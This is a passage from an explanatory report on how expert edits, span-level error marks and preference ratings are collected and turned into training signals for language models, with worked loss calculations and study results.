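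Doctors who answer real patients may also be less passive than those in simulations. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in live use. In the study's examples, doctors kept the pleasantries of the AI drafts but made substantive edits. They spent longer reading and no less time replying when drafts were available. In the pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used.

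The simulations may be closer to how developers collect corrections, because annotators who are paid to edit usually have to start from the draft, while a doctor can ignore a poor draft and write a reply from scratch.

Editing AI drafts may not save time. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. They concluded that doctors may spend more time editing the drafts than they would need to write a reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). If that also holds for training data, a developer loses one of the main reasons to ask for edits instead of answers written from scratch.

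### How often raters agree

Raters often disagree about the same text. Developers have tended to ask raters to choose between two answers rather than score each one separately, partly because they expect people to be more consistent when comparing. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 students on a graduate computer science course. The students scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs.

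| Agreement between two students | Separate scores | Choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| κ for the score, or for how much better one answer was | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same answer preferred, or both had no preference | 54% | 59% |
| No direct conflict over which answer was better | 86% | 81% |
| κ for which answer was better | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format was clearly more reliable. A student's scores and choices implied the same preference only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed. Most pairs that caused serious disagreement in one format didn't in the other. Some apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from how the question is put, or from one person judging differently on different days. The students weren't experts, and a five-point score isn't an accept-or-reject rating, so the results could differ for experts giving yes-or-no verdicts.

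Many disagreements between annotators are about taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. Leaving aside ties and slight preferences, annotators were split on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of one sample and 44% of the other, an unclear prompt in about a fifth of both, and errors in an answer in only 14% and 24%.

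Training can hide these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined scores from HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. Where annotators had agreed on the better answer, the model scored it 1.57 points higher on average, on a five-point scale. Where they had disagreed, the model scored one answer 1.22 points higher. Training an assistant with this reward model would push it towards one side of a dispute almost as strongly as towards an answer everyone preferred.

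Published agreement figures can also be much higher than the agreement among the raw judgments. Zhang and colleagues report κ values of 0.27 and 0.39 for their two datasets before any filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.89 for a related dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but also filtering. They collected three to five verdicts per pair, kept the three closest, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

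Filtering of this kind raises agreement even when the judgments are worthless. If five people accept or reject a draft by tossing coins, at least three of them will always give the same verdict, so keeping the three closest verdicts produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the six-step scale used for HelpSteer3-Preference, and those annotators were certainly not guessing, but a κ of 0.89 after filtering doesn't mean that two new annotators would agree nearly that well.

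### Do experts agree more than lay raters?

Experts often judge differently from lay raters. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers' judgments of supportive messages agreed only weakly with those of trained experts (median κ = 0.33) and were consistently more generous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of how people and language models label texts, found that crowd workers agreed less with human coders than language models did. Both studies suggest that developers should be careful about replacing experts with crowd workers, but neither shows that experts agree with one another.

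Psychiatrists sometimes agree very little about how good a chatbot's replies are. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health, using a shared rubric with eight criteria. Reliability was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on ADHD.

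Each psychiatrist had a coherent clinical philosophy, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They probably differed over how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. Averaging their scores would train a model towards a standard that none of them holds.

Other clinicians have agreed much more closely on similar material. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), experienced clinicians rated how safely chatbots handled simulated conversations involving suicide risk, and their ratings were generally consistent. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts assessed emotional-support replies. Their agreement (κ) was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsement, though the last figure is very uncertain because the sample was small (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The wording of the rubric may matter as much as the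 subject. Experts can probably agree more easily on whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts than on whether its reply was good overall.

This kind of disagreement persists when experts write corrections, and it can be harder to see. The oncologists' κ of 0.10 when they wrote their own replies suggests that experts differ at least as much in what they would write as in what they would accept. If the three psychiatrists each rewrote a reply to a suicidal user, they would likely write three quite different replies. A dataset with one revision per draft would include only one of these, and the developer couldn't tell that the other two psychiatrists would have objected to it.

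### Contractors who use AI

A person paid to write a correction may have used AI to write it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that suppliers had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. The projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told Cox that they see people using AI "all the time" and that suppliers constantly dismiss people for it. Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

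It is difficult to confirm that a contractor used AI. According to Cox, the suppliers have reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. An internal document forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions, because contractors could use the explanation to hide their AI use better. Some AI text must get through this system, and some honest people who write formulaically probably lose their jobs.

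So a developer who buys "human-written" text relies on the contractor's word and the supplier's ability to catch cheats. The dismissals show that suppliers enforce the ban at least some of the time, but Cox gives no figure for how much AI text they miss.

Text from a model can be useful training data. In the Countdown experiment described earlier, a small model learned more from GPT-4o's solutions than from its own correct first attempts. However, a developer can get such text for far less than a pharmacist charges, and it may contain the errors that the developer hired the pharmacist to find. If a pharmacist relies on a chatbot to check the paracetamol draft and the chatbot accepts the 8-gram dose, the wrong dose enters the training data with an expert's approval. Two contractors who consult the same chatbot would also agree with each other, which would look like independent confirmation.

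Dishonest ratings are even harder to detect, because a click contains no wording to examine. A fourth contractor, who had rated answers for various AI companies, told Cox that they sabotaged the work by choosing at random or picking the worst answer. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. They may be right where several people judge the same pair, because a majority can outvote a saboteur, but there is no such check on an editor who works alone on a draft.

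Some projects make it less convenient for annotators to cheat by using language models. Both of Nvidia's suppliers for HelpSteer3 took measures against this, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting for its crowd workers. But a contractor can still read a chatbot's answer on another screen and type it in.

### Safeguards in use

The most obvious safeguard is a second reviewer. Suppose each reviewer misses two thirds of the faulty drafts, as the physicians did in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, and that their misses are independent. A second reviewer would then reduce the share of faulty drafts that go unnoticed from 67% to 44%, and a third reviewer would reduce it to 30%. The gain would be smaller if later reviewers trusted a text because a colleague had already checked it. Another safeguard is to separate finding faults from fixing them,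 as Nvidia did for HelpSteer3. Reviewers who don't have to fix the faults they find have less reason to overlook the laborious ones.

Wang and colleagues also required every editor to summarize their changes. They then used a language model to compare each summary with the comments on the draft, and removed any comment that the editor appeared to have ignored. A summary also records what the editor meant to change, which a revised response does not, but it doesn't help with errors the editor never noticed.

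Written guidelines can settle many disputes over style in advance. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established style. They also required annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words and encouraged them to look up facts online. For the original HelpSteer dataset, annotators first had to pass a training course and trial assignments.

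Guidelines are less effective when experts disagree about what a good response is. The three psychiatrists shared a rubric but still gave conflicting scores, because they disagreed about how a chatbot should treat someone at risk. A developer could write a rule for such cases, but would have to decide which psychiatrist's approach to adopt.

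## How are marks on words and phrases turned into a training signal?

The simplest way to train on span marks is to convert them into numbers. Each token of the draft receives a weight, which is positive if the expert left the token alone and negative if the expert marked it as wrong. Training then maximises

Σ wₜ × log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the weight of token t. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary SFT on the draft. In their translation study, Kreutzer and colleagues used weights of +0.5 and −0.5.

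When the pharmacist marks the "8" in the paracetamol draft, the "8" gets a weight of −0.5 and the other 59 tokens each get +0.5. Suppose again that the model gave 90% to each good token and 70% to the "8". A language model computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes a token's score up or down in proportion to w × (1 − p), where w is the token's weight and p is its probability. Each good token therefore gets an upward push of 0.05, and the "8" gets a downward push of 0.15. This is the largest push on any single token, but the pushes on the other 59 add up to 2.95, almost 20 times as much.

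What replaces the "8" depends on the model's other options. If the "8" falls from 70% to 40% and the alternatives share the difference in proportion, the "4" rises from 20% to 40% and all the other wrong continuations rise from 10% to 20%. So a mark is most useful when the model's second choice is correct. (A developer can also use the mark to prompt a model to rewrite the draft, which avoids this problem.)

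### Marks against corrections in translation

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited ten annotators and gave each of them 300 sentences from a general-purpose translation model. Each annotator marked 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and could choose whether to mark or correct the other 100. They saw the sentences in order but without the rest of the talk, and they weren't allowed to use dictionaries.

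Correcting took about five times as long as marking and needed about 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character (0.6 against 0.03). The paper's conclusion that marks need "several orders of magnitude" less effort overstates the measured difference, since one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. When annotators could choose between the two, they marked 62% of the sentences, but most said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

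The annotators agreed less about marks than about corrections. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.201 for marks and 0.542 for corrections. Annotators were also less consistent with themselves when they marked the same sentence twice (0.522) than when they corrected it twice (0.820). These figures compare how much of a sentence people marked or changed, not which words they picked, so they don't show whether two annotators would find the same error.

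Part of the difference probably comes from how people decide whether a sentence is good enough. Annotators left 26.2% of sentences unmarked when marking but only 0.29% unedited when correcting, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Much of this was over-editing. In one case, the model translated "It was a thick forest" with a German word for "thick" that doesn't suit forests. The editor fixed that word but also replaced the good German for "It was" with a wordier phrase.

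Editors also missed real errors. The model had changed the program name "cadnano" to "Caboano", and the editor left the mistake in the corrected sentence. Kreutzer and colleagues call this form of anchoring the "telephone game" effect, in which editors miss a mistake that doesn't disturb the flow of a sentence because more obvious faults draw their attention.

Marking leaves less room for over-editing, but it doesn't record omissions, for example when the model dropped "ordinarily" from "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife".

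The researchers then fine-tuned the translation model on about 1,040 sentences of each kind. The error score in the table, translation edit rate, is roughly the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the model's output into an independent human translation.

| Training data | Error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
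| Marks, with weights +0.5 and −0.5 | 57.4 |
| Marks, with weights 1 and 0 | 57.5 |
| Random marks | 58.1 |
| One score per sentence, from the corrections | 57.4 |
| One score per sentence, from the marks | 57.6 |

Collecting a fifth of the corrections takes about as much work as collecting all the marks, so marks gave the better result for the same effort. Three bilingual raters compared some of the new translations with the original model's. They judged 64% at least as good after training on marks and 65% after training on corrections, but they rated translations clearly better more often after training on corrections (49% against 43%).

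The most surprising result in the table is the row for one score per sentence from the corrections. The researchers discarded the corrected text and the positions of the errors, then trained the model on its own draft, giving all the tokens in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words the editor had changed. This worked exactly as well as the full corrections, on this measure and on two others. Either the extra information in a correction adds little in translation, or about a thousand sentences and an automatic score were not enough to show its benefit. Random marks also produced 0.5 of the 1.2 points of improvement, perhaps because any further training on sentences from talks helps a model that has seen mostly other text. The study is good evidence that marking takes little effort and that models can be trained on the marks, but weaker evidence that it matters much which words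 people mark.

### How to make a wrong word less likely

A negative weight is a crude way to discourage a token. The downward push is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. Training pushes down a wrong word that has already fallen to 1% more than three times as hard as one at 70%. Because log p has no lower limit, training can go on lowering it indefinitely, which can damage the rest of the model.

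Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used the unlikelihood loss instead:

−log(1 − p)

The unlikelihood loss pushes against a wrong word in proportion to its probability p, so the push weakens as the word becomes less likely. The researchers trained translation models with 602 million parameters on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations in which professional translators had marked the errors. On an automatic error score where lower is better, the German model improved from 4.20 to 2.94 with the unlikelihood loss, but only to 3.48 when the researchers minimised the log-probability of the marked text. The Chinese model improved from 4.94 to 4.09 with the unlikelihood loss and to 4.73 with the other method.

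People often mark more than the faulty word. If the pharmacist highlights "8 grams" and the model gives "grams" a 99% probability after "8", penalising each token separately with the unlikelihood loss would push "grams" down harder than "8", simply because it is more probable. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the span as a unit:

−severity × log(1 − p_span)

where p_span is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the span. The model can reduce this product by lowering any of them. In the paracetamol example, the push on "8" would be about 30 times the push on "grams", which is close to what the pharmacist meant. The severity is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation, so this loss can treat a dangerous dose as more serious than a misplaced comma.

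They also ignore all unmarked text after the first error. The last 18 tokens of the paracetamol draft follow an incorrect "8", so training on them would teach the model to continue from an error it should no longer make. Leaving such text out helped a great deal in German (3.33 to 2.94) and not at all in Chinese. These translations averaged about 40 tokens, but in a long chatbot answer with a wrong number near the start, the rule would discard nearly everything the expert had approved.

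In German, training on the marks beat both SFT on the same translations, errors included, which scored 3.57 (lower is better), and DPO on pairs ranked by their total error severity, which scored 3.79. However, SFT on human translations and the machine translations without any marked error scored 2.95, close to the 2.88 from using the marks and the human translations together. The difference was statistically significant but small, so a developer who knew only which translations were free of errors could have gotten most of the benefit of marking. The machine translations also came from other systems that were on average better than the model in training, so they gave it more good text to imitate than a model's own drafts would.

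### Corrections that give extra weight to the changed words

A developer can recover the marks from corrections and use both. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLHF-V* with a model that describes images. They asked people to correct only the parts of a description that didn't match the picture, such as an object that wasn't there. The dataset covers 1,400 prompts, and responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

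Yu and colleagues trained on each draft and its correction with a variant of DPO in which the changed words count for more. In place of the usual log-probability of an answer, they use

(1/N) × [Σ log p over unchanged tokens + γ × Σ log p over changed tokens]

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of changed ones. They set γ to 5. In the revised paracetamol answer, the "4" and the liver warning would then account for 52% of the total weight, up from 18%. In the draft, the "8" would account for 8%, up from less than 2%.

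When an expert adds text, dividing by N slightly favours making good tokens shared by both responses less probable. In ordinary DPO, the 41 tokens before the dose cancel out, but here each has a weight of 1/124 in the revised response and 1/64 in the draft. The problem doesn't arise when a correction replaces words with the same number of tokens, as many corrections of image descriptions presumably do.

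After training, the share of detailed descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. In a separate test of 146 responses that people checked, the share with an error about objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

The extra weight on changed words contributed little to the improvement. With plain DPO on the same corrections, 57.5% of the 146 responses had an error, only three responses more than with the extra weight. Errors about position were rarer with the extra weight, but errors about number were more common. Part of the improvement came from training on an existing set of questions about images, which had reduced the share of responses with an error from 74.7% to 65.1% before the model was trained on corrections.

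The corrections themselves seem to have been valuable. Two hundred of them reduced errors about as much as 2,200 ranked pairs, although other researchers had collected those pairs for a different model. People who correct a segment change little besides the error, so the draft and the correction differ mainly where the draft was wrong, and plain DPO can already isolate the error.

### Machines that make the marks

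An expert's marks apply only to the drafts the expert has read, but training leads the model to write new answers that nobody has marked. One solution is to train a second model on people's marks and use it to judge new answers during reinforcement learning. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* proposed this because a single reward for a long text is a sparse signal. According to Zhang and colleagues, this method worked better than rewards for whole answers, but it depends on how well the second model marks.

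In much recent work, a machine makes the marks from the start. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model trained to find factual errors, which labels each sentence of an answer as right or wrong. The method samples several answers to each question and pairs the one with the highest share of correct sentences with the one with the lowest. Ordinary DPO would encourage any wrong sentences in the better answer and discourage the correct ones in the worse answer. Mask-DPO leaves both out of the calculation. If the paracetamol draft were the worse answer in a pair, training would discourage only its third sentence, which gives the dose.

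With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of correct sentences rose from 49% to 68% with ordinary DPO and to 78% with the mask. The model that made the training marks also did this scoring, which may have inflated the result. On an independent measure of factual accuracy, the gains were smaller, from 19% to 23% with ordinary DPO and to 26% with the mask.

The method also raised accuracy on biographies, a task the model had not trained on, from 30% to 39%. But the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 17 to 12, while the number of wrong ones fell from 32 to 15. The model became more accurate partly by stating fewer facts, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the reader needs.

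Machine marks can be poor substitutes for an expert's. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, mark errors in translations that people had also marked. Only 14% of the characters it marked fell within a human mark, and it found only 29% of what people had marked. Later models are much better, and checking facts against a document is easier than judging a translation. In *BALTO*, described below, a language model compared answers with reference documents. In 90 samples that people then checked, the model had caught 92% of the unsupported claims, but nearly one in five of the claims it flagged was actually supported. In the claims it flagged correctly, 95% of the words it singled out were faulty.

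Given the leaflet, a model of this kind could probably find the "8" in the paracetamol draft without a pharmacist. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a detector for individual wrong tokens and suggests it could supply training rewards. Experts are harder to replace when no document settles the question or documents conflict.

Marks can also help train a reward model that gives each text one overall score. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to judge grammar corrections. It learned to predict which of two corrections was better and whether each marked error in the original sentence had been fixed. Three language models supplied the labels for the second task by majority vote. That task was meant to stop the reward model from favouring any fluent sentence, and the model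 doesn't need the marks after training. It chose the same correction as human judges in about 80% of comparisons.

### How narrow should a mark be?

Factual errors often take up very little of an answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, found that wrong tokens made up an average of 2.8% of a model's answers to questions about finance, yet almost every set of eight answers to a question included at least one answer with an error. They trained models by reinforcement learning on answers like these, with a language model marking the smallest faulty part of each wrong claim, such as "11.4%" in a sentence about revenue. The weights are

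- −1 for each wrong token
- N⁻/N⁺ for each token in a correct claim, where N⁻ is the number of wrong tokens and N⁺ the number of tokens in correct claims
- 0 for everything else

The positive and negative weights in an answer therefore add up to zero. If 30 tokens of the paracetamol draft belonged to correct claims, each would get a weight of 1/30, and the "8" would get −1. With weights of +0.5 and −0.5, the total would be +14.5, and an answer could raise its total by including more safe statements. Li and colleagues give all tokens a weight of zero when an answer has no errors, which removes the incentive to pad.

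They tested several changes to this scheme on the finance questions with an 8-billion-parameter model. In the table, an answer counts as informative if it keeps enough of the information the original model would have given.

| Training | Answers without errors | Informative answers | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scheme | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| No weight on correct tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
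| Fixed weight of +1 on correct tokens | 49.6% | 77.4% | 38.4 |
| Whole wrong claim gets −1 | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| A fifth of the wrong tokens left unmarked | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
| A fifth of the correct tokens marked as wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Before training, only 34.6% of the answers were free of errors. Penalizing errors without rewarding correct text made the model less informative, and giving correct text a fixed reward left half the answers with an error. Marking only the faulty words worked much better than marking the whole claim, which suggests that the pharmacist's correction is more useful if it highlights the "8" rather than the whole sentence.

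False marks did more harm than missed ones, but the test included far more false marks. Wrong tokens are rare, so missing a fifth of them changes only a few labels, while falsely marking a fifth of the correct tokens changes many more. The result still suggests that a reviewer who marks anything slightly doubtful could do real damage.

The scheme worked less well with a 4-billion-parameter model. The share of its answers to the finance questions that were error-free rose from 57% to 89%, but only 42% of its answers were informative, and the product of the two rates fell from 57 to 37. This measure is biased towards the untrained model, because informativeness is judged against that model's own answers, so training can easily lower the product somewhat. Still, a user who wanted a full answer might have preferred the original model.

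Narrower marks are not always better. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe images and compared rewards for whole descriptions, parts of sentences and single objects. A language model had recorded which of 160 kinds of object appeared in each of 5,000 images. People checked 30 random images for each kind, and the labelling was repeated until a fresh sample had no mistakes. When the researchers penalised whole descriptions for invented objects, the share of these objects fell to 4%, but the model also mentioned far fewer of the objects that were there. Rewards for single objects made training unstable, and invented objects became more common.

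Rewarding parts of sentences separately avoided both problems. A part got a negative reward if it mentioned any invented object, a positive reward if it mentioned a real object for the first time, and a small penalty if it mentioned no objects. This training raised the model's combined score for accuracy and coverage from 76.5 to 82.8, while a standard method with one reward per description lowered it to 69.9.

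The two results may differ because some errors spread further than others. A wrong revenue figure can appear in an otherwise correct sentence, but a description that invents a dog tends to invent related details too, such as its collar and its place by the door. An expert should probably mark the error and everything that depends on it, and leave the rest of the answer unmarked.

### Marks taken from engineers' replies

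Experts also comment on a model's work while they use it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, collected conversations in which senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant. A language model read each reply and decided whether it showed approval or rejection of what the assistant had just done, so the engineers did no extra work. "No, revert it" is a rejection, while moving on to a new request may imply approval. The dataset has 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding the engineers' opening requests, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

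These marks are very wide, since each covers the assistant's entire response to a request. The team first used them to weight the SFT loss, and the results depended heavily on the weight of the rejected responses. These are average scores on three programming benchmarks:

| Weight of rejected responses | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary SFT) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 | 37.2% |

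Only a slight reduction in the weight given to rejected responses helped. A rejected response can contain dozens of sensible steps and one bad decision, so ignoring it entirely wastes a lot of good material. It is less clear why a weight of 0.5 was worse than 0, and some of the variation may be noise.

Giving a rejected response a weight of zero doesn't teach the model to avoid it, so the team applied the KTO loss to each approved or rejected response within a conversation and kept ordinary SFT for the neutral ones. The resulting model solved 59.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software, compared with 54.2% for ordinary SFT. On an internal benchmark, it solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for ordinary SFT.

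The labels depend heavily on the language model that interprets the replies. The team told it to record separately whether a complaint was fair, since an engineer may reject work that followed the instructions correctly. They also told it to quote the words that supported each label and, because it is "better to miss than to mislabel", to choose "neutral" when in doubt.

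## Can experts mark the faults and leave the rewriting to the model?

A developer can show the model its paracetamol draft with the pharmacist's mark on the "8", ask for a rewrite, and train on the result, rather than penalising the "8" and leaving its replacement to chance. The expert then only has to find the fault, which is usually quicker than fixing it. This works only if the model can find the right replacement once it is shown the fault.

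### From marks to preference pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues tested the idea with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and had GPT-4.1 write demanding questions about each. One question asked for a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Llama wrote two answers to each question from the document, and the researchers then turned people's reactions into training data:

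1. An annotator highlights passages they like or dislike in both answers, ticks reasons from a list (such as "It's too wordy"), and chooses the better answer.
2. Llama receives the question, the document, one answer and all of the annotator's marks on it. It rewrites one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and outputs the whole answer after each step.
3. A program measures how much each step changed. If a step seems to contain several edits, Llama has to redo the sequence.
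4. Each pair of neighbouring versions becomes a preference pair, with the later version labelled as better.

Suppose the pharmacist marks the "8", then marks the last sentence and comments that a liver warning should follow. The model changes the dose in the first step and adds the warning in the second, which gives two preference pairs. The versions in each pair differ in only one way, whereas two independently sampled answers would differ in dozens.

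The dataset covers 277 answers, in which people marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked. There was one rewriting step for each disliked passage. The highlights averaged about 80 words, so most covered far more than a single number.

Annotators took 455 seconds to mark up each pair of answers and choose between them, compared with 419 seconds to only choose. With 9% more time, each comparison yielded about ten preference pairs instead of one. Pairs made from the same answer overlap heavily, so ten of them are probably less useful than ten independent pairs.

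Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (κ = 0.47), but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this doesn't show real disagreement, because nobody had to mark every fault and an annotator might well have endorsed a colleague's marks. That explanation seems reasonable, but it also means that each rewrite fixes only the faults one person happened to mark.

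### What training on the rewrites achieved

The researchers trained several versions of Llama and had four people compare the models' answers to 40 new questions. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

In the table, "first edits" pairs the draft with the version after one fix, and "full rewrites" pairs the draft with the final version. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval for each model's distance from the best model.

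| Training data | Elo, human judges | Distance from the best | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
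| All 1,303 stepwise edits | 1634 | (best) | 1629 |

Training on stepwise edits worked significantly better than ordinary preference pairs, SFT and no training. Its 169-point lead over ordinary pairs means winning 73% of comparisons, but the interval runs from 51% to 81%. The interval is so wide because the human judges made only 263 comparisons among seven models, or 12 to 13 for each pairing.

The human judgments don't show that stepwise edits are better than first edits or full rewrites, because the intervals for both differences include zero. In the automatic judge's 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions, first edits were significantly worse than the best model, but full rewrites were not. A developer could probably ask for all the fixes at once and lose little.

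These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the paper doesn't describe the annotators as experts in the subjects of the documents. The rewriting prompt also included the source document, so Llama could look up many of the facts it needed. A harder test would be to have the model use a pharmacist's marks to correct an answer it wrote from memory.

### Why imitating the rewrites gained nothing

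SFT on the final rewrites barely changed the model's score (1377 against 1383), although the same rewrites were very useful in preference pairs. One likely reason is that Llama wrote the rewrites itself. Even with an annotator's guidance, they were probably close to what it would have written anyway, and 277 such examples can't change a model much. SFT also ignores the draft, so the loss contains no information about which habits the annotators disliked.

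Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found a similar pattern with comments from ordinary chats. In about a quarter of the user messages in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, the user tried again and gave some feedback, such as a request for more detail. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its answers in light of these messages. DPO on pairs of original and rewritten answers worked better than SFT on the rewrites alone. These researchers, too, attribute the difference to the lack of bad examples in SFT.

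SFT on rewrites can work when they come from a different model. In *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a separate "reviser" with up to 34 billion parameters improved a 7-billion-parameter model's answers. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the improved answers beat DPO on two standard benchmarks. The first version of the reviser sometimes made good answers worse, so the researchers trained it to recognise answers it should leave alone. (Nvidia's editing model for HelpSteer3 had the opposite fault and left too many bad drafts unchanged.)

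Nobody in the experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues wrote a correction by hand, so their SFT result is weak evidence about training on text that an expert writes. A pharmacist can add a warning that the model would almost never produce, and the model can learn something new from SFT on that text.

### How the model's rewrites compare with a professional's

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 professional writers with training in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, which were leading models at the time. They highlighted each faulty passage, labelled it with one of seven faults, such as cliché or lack of detail, and rewrote or deleted it themselves. Writers typically spent three hours on a batch of 25 paragraphs and earned $100, or about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph of about 200 words.

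The researchers then had the models rewrite the passages that the writers had marked, using 25 examples of writers' edits for each kind of fault. Twelve of the writers ranked the results, without seeing any paragraph they had worked on before. The writers' edits had an average rank of 1.53, the models' rewrites 1.99 and the unedited drafts 2.47, where 1 is best and 3 is worst. The models' rewrites improved the average rank about half as much as the writers' edits did.

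In a second set of paragraphs, the models both found and rewrote the faulty passages. The average rank of their rewrites was again 1.99, even though the models' marks matched the writers' less closely than the writers' marks matched one another's. The researchers conclude that the models were limited by their rewriting rather than by their ability to find faults. This weakens the case for paying experts only to mark faults, at least for prose style. Experts' marks are more useful for an error such as a dangerous dose, because a model that wrongly puts the limit at 8 grams is unlikely to mark it.

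The models were good at simplifying ornate sentences but mostly poor at adding specific detail. In one case, a writer edited a sentence to have a character "always leaving a 22% tip", while the model only paraphrased the original. The writer had to imagine that detail, just as a pharmacist has to draw on their own knowledge to add a liver warning.

### Using writers' edits to train a judge

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used an expanded set of 1,282 edited paragraphs to train a reward model for writing quality. It learned to pick the edited version from each pair and to predict the writer's score, from 1 to 10, for each version. Across five test sets, it chose the better text 74% of the time on average, while GPT-4o did so 41% of the time and usually chose AI-written text over human writing. The reward model's near-perfect score on one set, where it only had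 to choose human text over AI text, raised its average considerably. It did no better than chance (51%) on chat answers judged by crowds of ordinary users.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the writers' edits to list the faulty passages in a draft, write a replacement for each and swap them in. For each of 100 drafts, they generated 20 edited versions and discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen remaining version and the highest-scoring version. Three writers ranked each set, for 300 rankings in total.

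| Version | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edit with the highest score | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits. A randomly chosen edit was only slightly better than the draft, even after the reward model had removed the worst ones. The reward model's rankings matched the writers' preferences 66% of the time overall, 55% when two scores were within half a point, and about 80% when they were more than three points apart.

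With this arrangement, writers do the slow work of rewriting only once. The trained judge can then choose among any number of model rewrites, although generating 20 versions of every answer makes an assistant more expensive to run. The study didn't train an assistant to write better first drafts, and it didn't compare the chosen edits with edits by professionals.

### Comments in place of marks

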